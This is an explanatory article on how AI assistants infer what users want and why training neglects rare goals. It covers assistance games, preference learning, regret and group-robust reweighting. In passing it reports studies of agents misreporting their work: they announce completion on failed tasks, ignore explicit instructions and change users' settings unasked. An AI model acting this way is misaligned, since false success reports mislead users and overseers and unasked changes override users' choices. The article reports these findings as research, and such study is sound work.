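# Making assistant agents serve rare human goals as well as common ones

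## How an assistant learns what people want

An AI assistant is a program that carries out tasks for a person, such as answering a question, drawing a picture or booking a train. People seldom say in full what they want, so the assistant has to infer the rest. Developers therefore train assistants on large numbers of examples from other people, and the assistant bases its guesses about a new person on what those people wanted. This works well for most users, but it may not for a user with a *rare goal*, which is something a person wants from the assistant that makes up a small share of the goals in its training data.

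In the summer of 2025 Jess Smith, a former Paralympic swimmer from Australia, uploaded a photograph of herself to ChatGPT and asked for a smarter headshot. *Generative AI initially excludes people with disabilities, reflecting default biases* (Rufo, 2025) reports that she specified she was missing her left arm from below the elbow. Digital Watch's *A Paralympian's fight to be seen by AI* reports that every picture showed her with two arms or with a prosthetic. ChatGPT drew her accurately only months later, after press coverage and reported updates to the model. ChatGPT said it had lacked the data, but this is weak evidence about the cause because a chatbot can't reliably report what is in its training set.

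A wrong picture is easy to spot and throw away, but current agents also act through people's own accounts. OpenAI's Dots browse, send email and make purchases with whatever access the user gives them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Meta's *Introducing Muse* presents a rival that works across the apps a person uses daily. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises that Dots "find ways to help before you ask", which means acting on goals that nobody has stated.

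Even an ordinary errand calls for some guessing. People delegate with short, under-specified instructions and leave the agent to settle the rest, as Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, point out. They also collected 6,623 agent failures that users had described on Reddit, and in 13.0% of them the agent had ignored an explicit instruction. (Reddit complaints are a poor guide to how often something happens. In a follow-up survey the ranking of failures on Reddit bore no relation to how many users had met each one.)

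Machine-learning researchers have three families of methods for helping small groups in the training data, where a *group* is a set of users or examples that share a goal or a preference pattern. Worst-group training concentrates on whichever group currently fares worst. Reweighting makes each example from a small group count for more, and resampling draws such examples more often. Researchers developed these methods largely for classifiers, which are programs that attach a label to a picture or a text. An assistant must also infer a goal before it can serve it, so whether the methods carry over depends largely on how the assistant learns about goals. The two main ways are assistance games and preference learning.

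### Assistance games

An *assistance game* is a model of help in which a person and an assistant share one reward, which only the person knows at the start. Researchers introduced the idea as "hidden-goal MDPs" in 2014 and as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning" in 2016. The notation here follows *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025).

The world is in some state $s$, which might be the files on a laptop plus the conversation so far. At each step the human takes an action $a^H$, the assistant takes an action $a^R$, and the state changes with probabilities that depend on both. The human's goal is represented by *reward parameters* $\theta$, which can be anything that specifies the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that for a programming job, they could be the set of tests the finished program should pass. The human and the assistant receive the same reward $R(s,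 a^H, a^R; \theta)$, but only the human sees $\theta$. The assistant has to choose its actions based on the history $h$ of states and actions so far.

At the start of each game a random draw fixes the first state and the goal, from a distribution $p(s_1, \theta)$. The part of it that concerns $\theta$ is the *goal distribution*: how often each goal occurs among the users, real or simulated, on whom developers train the assistant. Write $\pi_H$ for the human's policy (a rule giving the probability of each action, given the state and the goal) and $\pi_R$ for the assistant's policy (the same, given the history). The joint return is then

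$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\big[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} R_T\big], \qquad \text{where } R_t = R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta).$$

Developers compute $J$ by drawing a goal, letting both players act for $T$ steps, adding up the shared rewards with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and averaging over many such games. If they hold the human's policy fixed, the assistant policy with the highest $J$ is a *best response* to that human. During training, the fixed human is usually a *simulated user*, a model that plays the human and pursues a goal the assistant cannot see. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that the assistant may do badly with real people if they communicate differently from the simulated user.

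The formula for $J$ contains no instruction to infer anything. Inference comes in because the reward depends on $\theta$, and an assistant that acts without regard to $\theta$ collects less of it. The ideal assistant holds a belief, a probability for each possible goal, and updates it by Bayes' rule as the human acts:

$$b_t(\theta) \propto p(s_1, \theta) \prod_{k=1}^{t-1} \pi_H(a^H_k \mid s_k, \theta).$$

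The belief in a goal is proportional to how common that goal was to begin with, times the probability that a person with that goal would have done what this person did. (The assistant's own actions and the changes of state drop out, since neither depends on $\theta$ once the history is known.)

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested agents on a simulated phone, and one scenario illustrates the update. A user asks for fewer distractions while reading, and the phone is already playing ocean sounds that the user had set. Agents switched the sounds off to create silence and did not restore them afterwards.

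Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine in ten people who make this request want silence and one in ten wants only the sea. The words of the request fit both goals equally well, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 for silence. But the user had earlier switched on the ocean, which counts as an action in the same game. If a person who wants silence for reading would have done this one time in twenty, and a person who wants the sea one time in two, the odds become 9 × 0.05 to 1 × 0.5, or 0.45 to 0.50, and the sea is now slightly the better guess. This evidence was in the phone's settings, but the agents rarely looked at existing settings before changing them.

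They also could not ask the user questions, because the test did not allow it. In an assistance game, the assistant can choose to ask a question, which is worthwhile whenever the value of the answer outweighs the interruption.

The 9 to 1 ratio in this example is the goal distribution. In an assistance game, it serves as the *prior*, the assistant's belief before the person has done anything. No program can list a probability for every goal when there are very many (the Minecraft building game in *AssistanceZero* has more than $10^{400}$), so in practice a neural network learns to make the predictions. It trains on games whose goals were drawn from $p$, and so it learns the prior without anyone entering it by hand.

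### Learning from preferences

Most general-purpose assistants learn instead through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers show annotators two responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. These records are called *preference data*. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) divides the procedure into three phases.

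The developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good examples of the work they want it to do. The result is the *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Next they train a *reward model*, which scores responses. To get from choices to scores they need an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has some unknown reward $r(x, y)$, and that the probability of an annotator preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

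$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two responses and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. Only the gap between the two rewards matters. With no gap the annotator picks either response half the time; a gap of 1 makes it 73%, and a gap of 2 makes it 88%. Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, by minimising

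$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log \sigma(\Delta)\big], \qquad \text{where } \Delta = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l),$$

with $y_w$ the response that the annotator preferred, $y_l$ the other one, and $\mathcal{D}$ the whole collection of comparisons, over which the loss is averaged. A pair that the model scores the right way round by 1 adds 0.31 to the loss before averaging, and a pair it scores the wrong way round by 1 adds 1.31.

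In the last phase the developers train the assistant's policy $\pi$ to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{P}_x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. $\beta$ sets how heavily each unit of divergence is penalized, and $\mathcal{P}_x$ is the distribution of prompts. A reward model is imprecise, so without the penalty, training tends to produce strange responses that score well but don't help anyone.

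*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. The penalised problem has an exact solution $\pi^*$, and rearranging that solution expresses the reward through the policy:

$$r(x, y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big].$$

The awkward term is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can compute from the language model itself:

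$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi; \mathcal{D}) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

If training has doubled the preferred response's probability relative to the reference model and halved the other response's, then with $\beta = 1$ the policy implies that annotators choose the preferred response 80% of the time.

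These formulas do not include $\theta$. The reward $r(x, y)$ depends only on a prompt and a response, so it can't account for who is asking unless the prompt reveals it. The goal distribution instead enters through the data, where it depends on which annotators the company hired, which prompts they saw, and how many comparisons each supplied. It enters again through $\mathcal{P}_x$ when the policy trains. If 3% of the comparisons come from people with an unusual preference, then 3% of the terms in the loss reflect it, and a single reward model has to average their preferences with everyone else's. Ramesh and colleagues call this a "one-size-fits-all" approach.

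Preference training largely settles what a good response is before any particular user arrives, whereas an assistance game leaves the user's goal open and gives the assistant a reason to look for it. Laidlaw and colleagues criticize RLHF on these grounds, arguing that because annotators rate single responses, the assistant learns to produce an impressive answer at once instead of asking what the user meant. That seems to describe common practice accurately, but the mathematics doesn't require it. If annotators preferred a good question to a confident guess, the reward model would score good questions highly. A long conversation is also part of the prompt $x$, so a language model trained on preferences can still pick up clues about the user as it goes.

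### Average performance, worst-group performance and regret

Judging whether an assistant serves rare goals badly requires a way to score it. Let $J_g$ be the assistant's performance on group $g$, and $p_g$ that group's share of users. *Average performance* is $\sum_g p_g J_g$, which weights each group by its size. *Worst-group performance* is the smallest $J_g$, whatever the group's size. If performance is measured as a loss, where lower is better, it is the largest group loss. *Regret* is the gap between the best achievable performance on a goal and the assistant's performance on the same goal, $\max_{\pi'} J_g(\pi') - J_g(\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the assistant's policy.

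Take two assistants and two goals, with made-up scores out of 100:

| | Common goal (95% of users) | Rare goal (5% of users) |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 90 | 20 |
| Assistant B | 84 | 60 |
| Best achievable | 92 | 65 |

Assistant A has the better average, 86.5 against 82.8, so a developer who looks only at the average will ship it. But B has much better worst-group performance, 60 against 20. A's regret is 2 points on the common goal and 45 on the rare one, while B's is 8 on the common goal and 5 on the rare one.

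Those last two numbers show why regret and worst-group performance can favor training on different goals. B scores lowest on the rare goal, so training to raise the lowest score would keep working on that goal, even though B can gain only 5 more points there. Training to reduce the largest regret would switch to the common goal, where B can gain 8 points. B scores low on the rare goal partly because the goal is hard, and nobody scores above 65 on it.

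Calculating regret requires the bottom row of the table, though, which is hard to obtain for a real assistant. Regret also depends on whose performance goes in that row. An assistant told the goal will do at least as well as the best assistant that has to infer it, and usually better. If regret is measured against the informed assistant, some of it comes from not knowing what the person wants, and no amount of training on the rare goal will remove that part.

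## What makes a goal rare, and why training neglects it

In the made-up comparison of Assistants A and B, 5% of users had the rare goal, but that figure doesn't explain why A served them so badly. A might have misread what they wanted, or understood them but lacked the skill to help. These failures need different remedies, so this section separates four kinds of rare goal.

### Four kinds of rare goal

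An assistant can miss a rare goal even when the request makes it plain. Jess Smith told ChatGPT about her missing arm, and it still got the image wrong. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a similar problem with text. When reasoning models received familiar problems with an unusual condition added, they tended to fall back on the familiar version. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence, but 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the result is still instructive because how common a sentence is should make no difference to decoding it.

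A rare goal can also look like a common one. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 well-known riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and the answer is simply that three days have passed. Nine language models averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered riddles, while people scored 50.5% and 80.5%. The better the models had memorised a riddle, the worse they did on its altered version. All nine ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the problem is probably smaller for assistants that reason before they answer.

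The altered riddles contain the clue, but often a request has none. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes how the agent Magentic-UI looked up admission prices in Seattle. It consistently assumed that the user lived in Washington State when it checked the children's museum, whose website lists every price on one page, and that the user didn't when it checked the aquarium, whose website requires residents to tick a box. The agent's assumption seems to have depended on the layout of the website, so it can fail even users who aren't unusual.

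Other rare goals are hard to carry out even when the assistant knows what the person wants, for example because the person keeps their files in an app with an odd menu structure. *MobileBench-OL* (2026), a Chinese test of agents that operate phones, includes a subset of apps with uncommon structures, and agents did worse on it. In *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026), average success on one set of file-management tasks ranged from 65.4% in one app to 33.3% in another. Neither result separates rarity from difficulty. More practice would help with rarity, but some of the difficulty would remain however much the agent practised, and regret leaves out that remaining difficulty.

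Finally, a goal may be absent from training. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that recommend flights to simulated travellers. Each traveller attaches a weight to departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and prefers the flight with the best weighted sum. This scheme can't represent a real traveller who likes to leave around midday, because a weighted sum can favor early or late departures but never the middle. An ideal Bayesian assistant therefore gives that goal a prior of zero, and no amount of evidence can raise it.

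One person's goal can be of several kinds at once. Smith's was plain, but ChatGPT may also have found it hard to draw.

### Rare among people, or rare for one person

So far, a rare goal has meant one that few people have. In *PersonalAlign*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead measure how often a goal recurs in one person's history. They used two months of Android phone records from 91 people and treated the first 80% of each person's records as history. For each later request, they measured how closely it resembled the most similar past requests, and whether those had come at similar times and in similar settings.

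The scores fell into three clusters. *Moment intents* are one-offs. *Preference intents* are recurring choices that people tend to leave out of their instructions, such as which app to shop in. *Routine intents* recur so regularly that an agent could offer to help before the person asks. After human checking, the benchmark contained 775 preference intents and 215 routine ones.

Whether a goal is rare can depend on whether we count across all users or within one person's history. Ordering kosher groceries every Thursday is rare among users overall but routine for the person who does it. If the same person buys a baby shower gift, that goal is common among users but may occur only once in their history.

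A personal history helps in the first case. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls such a history a "front-loaded prior over the user", and the assistant can use it in place of the prior it learned from everyone else. When Lyu and colleagues removed the preferences from users' instructions, GPT-5.1's share of correct steps fell from 26.4% to 20.3%. Its score on a second measure, which penalizes early mistakes more, fell from 52.3 to 22.9. Under the same vague instructions, a memory of the user's habits raised another model, Qwen3-VL, from 26.6 to 42.3 on the second measure.

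The same history can mislead when a person wants something out of character. Lyu and colleagues found that moment intents dominate for most users, but their benchmark doesn't score them, so it doesn't show how much relying on habit hurts performance in those cases. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) offers a hint. It simulated 1,000 people who revealed their preferences in passing while asking a chatbot for other things, then tested whether models picked up on those preferences. Models were right 42.1% of the time about the user's own preferences, but only 17.5% of the time when they had to tell another person's preferences from the user's (with a wide margin of error). A model that helps someone with a friend's email may therefore attribute the friend's tastes to the user.

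### How much evidence a rare goal needs

The prior matters because it determines how much a person has to do before the assistant guesses right. Suppose that a share $p$ of users have the rare goal, that everyone else has the common one, and that each action the person takes is $k$ times likelier under the rare goal. After $n$ such actions, the odds in favor of the rare goal are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times k^n, \qquad \text{which exceed 1 when} \quad n > \frac{\log\big((1-p)/p\big)}{\log k}.$$

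With a 1% prior, the odds of the rare goal start at 1 to 99. If $k = 3$, each action triples them, so after four actions they are 81 to 99 and the common goal is still the better guess. A fifth action raises them to 243 to 99, a probability of 71%. With a 50% prior, a single action raises the probability of the rare goal to 75%.

| Share of users with the rare goal | Actions needed if each is 3 times likelier | Actions needed if each is 1.5 times likelier |
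|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3 | 6 |
| 1% | 5 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 7 | 18 |

Suppose a rare goal has a 1% prior and each action the person takes is three times likelier under it than under the common goal. The assistant then needs to see five actions before the rare goal becomes the more probable one. That number grows slowly as goals get rarer, so a long collaboration should reveal even a very rare goal, but a one-sentence errand may be finished before the fifth action. The actions must also be independent evidence, so repeating the same ambiguous request five times does not triple the odds each time. A single sentence that is a thousand times likelier under the rare goal is enough to overcome the 1% prior, so inference is not the obstacle when the request makes the goal plain.

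An assistant that waits for five actions before guessing the rare goal behaves correctly if the aim is good average performance. Suppose 10 of 1,000 users have the rare goal, and 60% of them take an action that 20% of the other 990 also take. Then 6 people with the rare goal and 198 with the common one take it. An assistant with a 50% prior on the rare goal would guess "rare" for all 204 and be wrong about 198. With the accurate prior of 1%, it would guess "common" for all 204. That gives the fewest wrong guesses, 6, but all 6 are about people with the rare goal.

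Real language models only approximate this arithmetic. In the flight test, the assistant saw which of three flights the traveller preferred in each of five rounds. A model with no special training agreed with an ideal Bayesian reasoner about one time in three, as often as expected by chance. Fine-tuning on the travellers' true choices raised agreement to 69%, and fine-tuning on the ideal reasoner's own recommendations raised it to 84%. The model evidently learned more about how to update from a good reasoner's guesses than from the right answers. But Tsvilodub and colleagues measured agreement with the ideal reasoner, which would itself be slow to recognize an unusual traveller.

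The simulated conversations from Jiang and colleagues come closer to showing that models rely on a prior. Models identified 48.9% of preferences that fitted a stereotype of the person, 41.6% of neutral ones and 33.0% of those that went against the stereotype. This looks like a prior overriding what the person had revealed, and Jiang and colleagues interpret it that way. However, they sorted preferences by asking a model what sort of person would hold them, which measures how well a preference fits a stereotype, not how common it is.

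### How training can tolerate failure

An assistant that correctly infers a rare goal may still not have learned how to help with it. Suppose a goal makes up 1% of training and performance is scored from 0 to 1. A policy that scores 0 on this goal and 1 on everything else averages 0.99, while a perfect policy averages 1. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum could therefore produce either one.

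More generally, a group's contribution to the average shortfall is its share times its regret. If training allows an average shortfall of $\varepsilon$, a group with share $p_g$ can have regret as high as $\varepsilon / p_g$ when the other groups have none. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a group that makes up 5% of the data can have a regret of 0.2, and a group that makes up 1% can have a regret of 1, which means it loses everything. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a version of this for agents that learn to pursue the wrong goal.

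This shows only that neglect is possible. A model could still learn the rare goal, perhaps because it resembles common ones. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) gives some idea of when this happens. The study added a task to models' training data at different frequencies. Models learned more frequent tasks first, and larger models learned rare tasks that smaller ones did not. Models also ended with a higher loss on the task when its examples came in bunches with long gaps between them than when the same number came steadily. A model may therefore neglect a rare goal because it forgets the goal between examples, as well as because the goal has little weight in the average. Extra examples added by resampling probably help more if they are spread out.

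Most tests also report an average, which can hide this neglect from developers. *GUITAR* (2026), a study of agents that operate apps through the screen, found that rarely visited screens contributed little to the overall success rate, whatever the agents did on them. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked language models separately for 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. The individual rankings had an average correlation with the overall ranking of 0.04 under one scoring method and 0.43 under another. The lower figure probably exaggerates how much people differ, both because the other method gave a much higher one and because one person's votes make a noisy ranking. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites evidence that models of human preference have the same weakness, since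 they mispredict minority annotators even when they capture the majority well.

### Failures that nobody reports

Users might still complain about a failure that tests miss. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) looked at how often they do, using WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users got free access in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. After filtering, the sample held 168,563 English conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tagged each one for 28 signals, such as a user's correction, an off-topic answer or a failure to meet the user's goal. Potts and Sudhof each checked 100 conversations by hand.

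Claude tagged 29,640 conversations, or 18%, as failing the user's goal. In 78% of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. This is partly because in 63.5% of the conversations the user wrote only one message, and so had no chance to object in the chat. Among longer conversations, 54.7% still had no such sign.

The most common silent failure was what Potts and Sudhof call "the drift", where the AI pursues a goal related to the user's but different from it. We would expect this when an assistant mistakes a rare goal for a common one. In a follow-up on about a thousand failures, Claude Opus classified 79% as cases where the AI answered when it should have cleared up an ambiguity. It also rated 94% of the failures as likely to persist in a more capable model, though this is one model's rating of a hypothetical, and the chats came from GPT-4.

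The study did not record how common each user's goal was, so it can't show whether people with rare goals complain less than others. Even if they complain at the same rate, their complaints can be overlooked. Suppose 1% of 10,000 users have a rare goal and the assistant fails all of them, while it fails 10% of everyone else. If 22% of failed users complain in both groups, the developer receives about 22 complaints about the rare goal and 218 about other things. A team that works through the most common complaints first may never reach the rare goal. If the people it failed then stop using the assistant, the next round of training data will contain even fewer examples from them.

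When an agent fails, the person using it may not know there is anything to complain about. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents working in AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps whose databases show whether a task was done. Among agents that explicitly announce completion, 75.8% of failures ended with the agent reporting success.

### What researchers have measured

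The most direct evidence about common and rare preferences comes from film and restaurant data. *SPECTRA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2027) fine-tuned a language model on people's past activity to predict how their future activity would divide among categories. The data covered 19,293 users and 19 film genres on MovieLens, and 9,755 users and 26 types of business on Yelp.

The researchers compared two ways of getting a prediction from the same model. In direct generation, the model lists a person's top five categories, and each gets an equal share of the probability. In SPECTRA, the researchers ask the model a yes-or-no question about every category and convert the scores it assigns to "yes" and "no" into a probability for each. They measured the distance between the prediction and the person's real behavior with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical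 and 1 when they don't overlap. SPECTRA reduced the divergence from 0.510 to 0.316 on MovieLens and from 0.530 to 0.298 on Yelp. On MovieLens, the improvement was 1.28 times as large for the quarter of users who leaned most towards rare categories as for the quarter who leaned least towards them. On Yelp, it was 1.13 times as large.

So a model can hold information about a rare preference that its written answer leaves out. Some of the gap is built into the comparison, since a list of five gives every other category a probability of zero. Zhang and colleagues also argue that generation favors categories whose names were common in pretraining. They model the probability of writing category $c$ as

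$$\log \pi(c) = z(c) + \lambda \log f(c) + C_0,$$

where $z(c)$ is the model's estimate of the person's preference, $f(c)$ is how often the category's name appeared in pretraining, $\lambda$ is the strength of the bias and $C_0$ is a constant. If $\lambda = 1$ and a person likes two categories equally, the one whose name is 100 times rarer is 100 times less likely to appear. They did not estimate $\lambda$, so this remains a plausible mechanism.

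SPECTRA's predictions are too high for rare categories and too low for common ones. It gave the rarest third of film genres 23.9% of the probability, though they made up only 9.7% of what people watched. Direct generation also overshot there, at about 22%. On Yelp, food and restaurants accounted for 63.9% of real activity, but SPECTRA predicted 8.7%. Some of the benefit to people with unusual tastes may therefore come from spreading probability widely rather than from predicting who likes what. That can't explain all of it, because SPECTRA also ranked each person's categories much more accurately than direct generation did.

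Predicting that someone likes film noir is very different from completing an errand for them. Almost no research from 2025 and 2026 seems to directly measure how agents' success varies with how often users have each goal. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* covers an analysis of a million Claude conversations and a million records from business software, which found that success falls as tasks become more complex. Complex tasks aren't necessarily rare, but a company with records on that scale could sort the same results by how common each task was.

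Rare goals are difficult partly because there are so few examples of them. *ProAgentBench* (2026) sorted 7,222 real uses of language models by the user's goal. Looking up information made up 35.10% of them, and error correction made up 0.01%, a single request. Nobody can estimate a success rate from one request, so a benchmark that copies the natural mix of goals will have too few rare ones to show how well the agent handles them.

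## Reweighting and group DRO in ordinary classification

Researchers who study classifiers got round this shortage by building datasets in which rare examples are easy to count and to test on. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made one called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs, pasted them onto new backgrounds and trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on its usual background:

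| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The background is a *spurious correlation*, a clue that usually suggests the right answer but has nothing to do with what makes it right. A model that uses only the background classifies 95% of the training images correctly but gets every gull in a forest wrong. The 56 waterbirds on land resemble the rare goals that look like common ones, because in both cases the usual clue suggests the wrong answer.

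Researchers often use two other datasets alongside it. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognize blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. When the second sentence contains a word like "never", it usually contradicts the first. The smallest group is the 1,521 pairs (out of 206,175) where the second sentence contains such a word but follows from the first.

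### Fixed weights and balanced sampling

Average-case training minimises the mean loss over all $n$ examples, so the waterbirds on land supply 56 of the 4,795 terms, or 1.2%. *Reweighting* multiplies each example's loss by a fixed factor that is larger for small groups. The usual choice is inverse frequency. With $K$ groups, of which group $g$ has $n_g$ examples, the factor is $w_g = n/(K n_g)$, and the training loss becomes

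$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{g(i)}\,\ell_i \;=\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{g=1}^{K}\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\ell_i ,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $g(i)$ is its group. Each group now counts equally, whatever its size. On Waterbirds the factor is 21.4 for a waterbird on land and 0.34 for a landbird on land, so one of the former counts as much as 62 of the latter.

*Resampling* keeps the loss unchanged but changes how often each example is drawn. In its balanced form, the training program picks one of the $K$ groups uniformly at random, then picks an example uniformly at random from that group. An example in group $g$ is drawn with probability $1/(K n_g)$, so the expected loss of a draw equals the right-hand side of the formula above.

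The two methods can still behave differently, because networks train on a few examples at a time. If each step uses one image, a waterbird on land appears about once in 86 steps under reweighting, and it moves the model 21.4 times as far as it would without the weight. Under balanced sampling, one appears every fourth step on average and moves the model by the normal amount.

The large steps can overshoot. Say a parameter is 1 unit away from the best value for waterbirds on land, and a normal step would close a tenth of the distance. A step 21.4 times as long moves it 2.14 units, so it lands 1.14 units away on the other side, and the next step, scaled the same way, leaves it 1.30 units away. Smaller steps would prevent this but slow down everything else. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) attributes the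 advantage of resampling, which it reports in regression, classification and reinforcement learning, partly to this kind of instability.

### How weights fade

A weight matters most when a model has to trade some examples off against others. Large networks often don't have to, because they can fit every training example, rare or common. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small photographs, with weights on the two classes that ranged from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often a network answered "dog". By the end of 1,000 passes through the data, most of that effect had gone. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed about a given test image. Networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time. (The 82% compares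 majority votes of nine networks each, which smooths out some disagreement.)

The usual loss function explains why this happens. When a classifier gets an example right by a large margin $m$, its loss is roughly $e^{-m}$. A weight $w$ turns this into

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)},$$

so a weight of 256 has the same effect as subtracting $\ln 256 \approx 5.5$ from the margin. Once the model has every training example right, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its margins together. A deduction of 5.5 is a lot from a margin of 6 and very little from a margin of 600. In the limit, a linear classifier settles on the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples of either class, and the position of that boundary doesn't depend on the weights at all. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a formal account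 of the effect.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extend the result to weights that change during training ("ERM", or empirical risk minimization, is the technical name for average-case training). Their simplest case is a linear model $f$ with more parameters than training examples and a squared loss. Each step changes the parameters $\theta$ by

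$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,\big(f(x_i) - y_i\big)\,x_i ,$$

where $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its correct output, $q_i$ its current weight and $\eta$ the step size. The parameters only ever move along the directions $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The weights change how far they move along each one but never add a new direction. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one of the points that the model can reach in this way fits every example. Any weighting that brings the training error to zero must therefore end there, and so must average-case training.

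Zhai and colleagues checked this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Average-case training, reweighting and group DRO all arrived at the same parameters. They also proved an approximate version for extremely wide networks trained for a very long time, conditions unlike most practical training. Byrd and Lipton needed more than 100 passes through the training data before the effect of extreme weights settled in BERT, a language model that developers typically fine-tune for three or four passes. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, retrained the final layer of several networks for ten times the usual number of steps without reaching the boundary that the theory predicts. Weights therefore probably keep much of their effect in a short fine-tuning run.

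In longer runs, *regularization* (techniques that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely) can preserve some of the weights' effect. An L2 penalty discourages large parameters, which keeps the margins from growing indefinitely, and early stopping ends training before the model has fitted everything. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not.

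A mild penalty isn't enough. Zhai and colleagues prove for very wide networks that if a regularized model's training error still falls below $\varepsilon$, its predictions differ from those of average-case training by at most order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. On the six digits, a penalty of 0.1 left all three methods at the same solution, while a penalty of 10 led them to different solutions. Byrd and Lipton object that this is a strange way to control a weight, because the influence of the rare examples then depends on the strength of the penalty, which nobody has a principled way to choose.

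### How group DRO works

Inverse-frequency weights depend only on the size of each group, but a small group can be easy and a large one hard. *Group DRO* (group distributionally robust optimization) instead adjusts the weights during training according to each group's current loss. It looks for the model whose worst group loss is as low as possible:

$$\min_\theta \max_{g} L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_{g=1}^{K} q_g L_g(\theta),$$

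where $L_g$ is the mean loss on group $g$, and the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The two sides are equal because a weighted average is highest when all the weight is on the largest loss. Training starts with equal weights and repeats three steps:

1. Measure the current loss $L_g$ of each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight by $\exp(\nu L_g)$, where $\nu$ is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
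3. Change the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$.

If two groups have weights of 0.5 each and losses of 0.2 and 1.0, and the step size is 1, the first weight becomes $0.5 \times e^{0.2} = 0.611$ and the second $0.5 \times e^{1.0} = 1.359$. Dividing by their sum, 1.970, gives new weights of 0.31 and 0.69. If the losses stayed the same for another round, the weights would move to 0.17 and 0.83. Normally the extra weight brings the second group's loss down, and if that loss falls below the first group's, the weights start to move back. Developers usually take smaller steps. With a step size of 0.1, the first round would give weights of 0.48 and 0.52.

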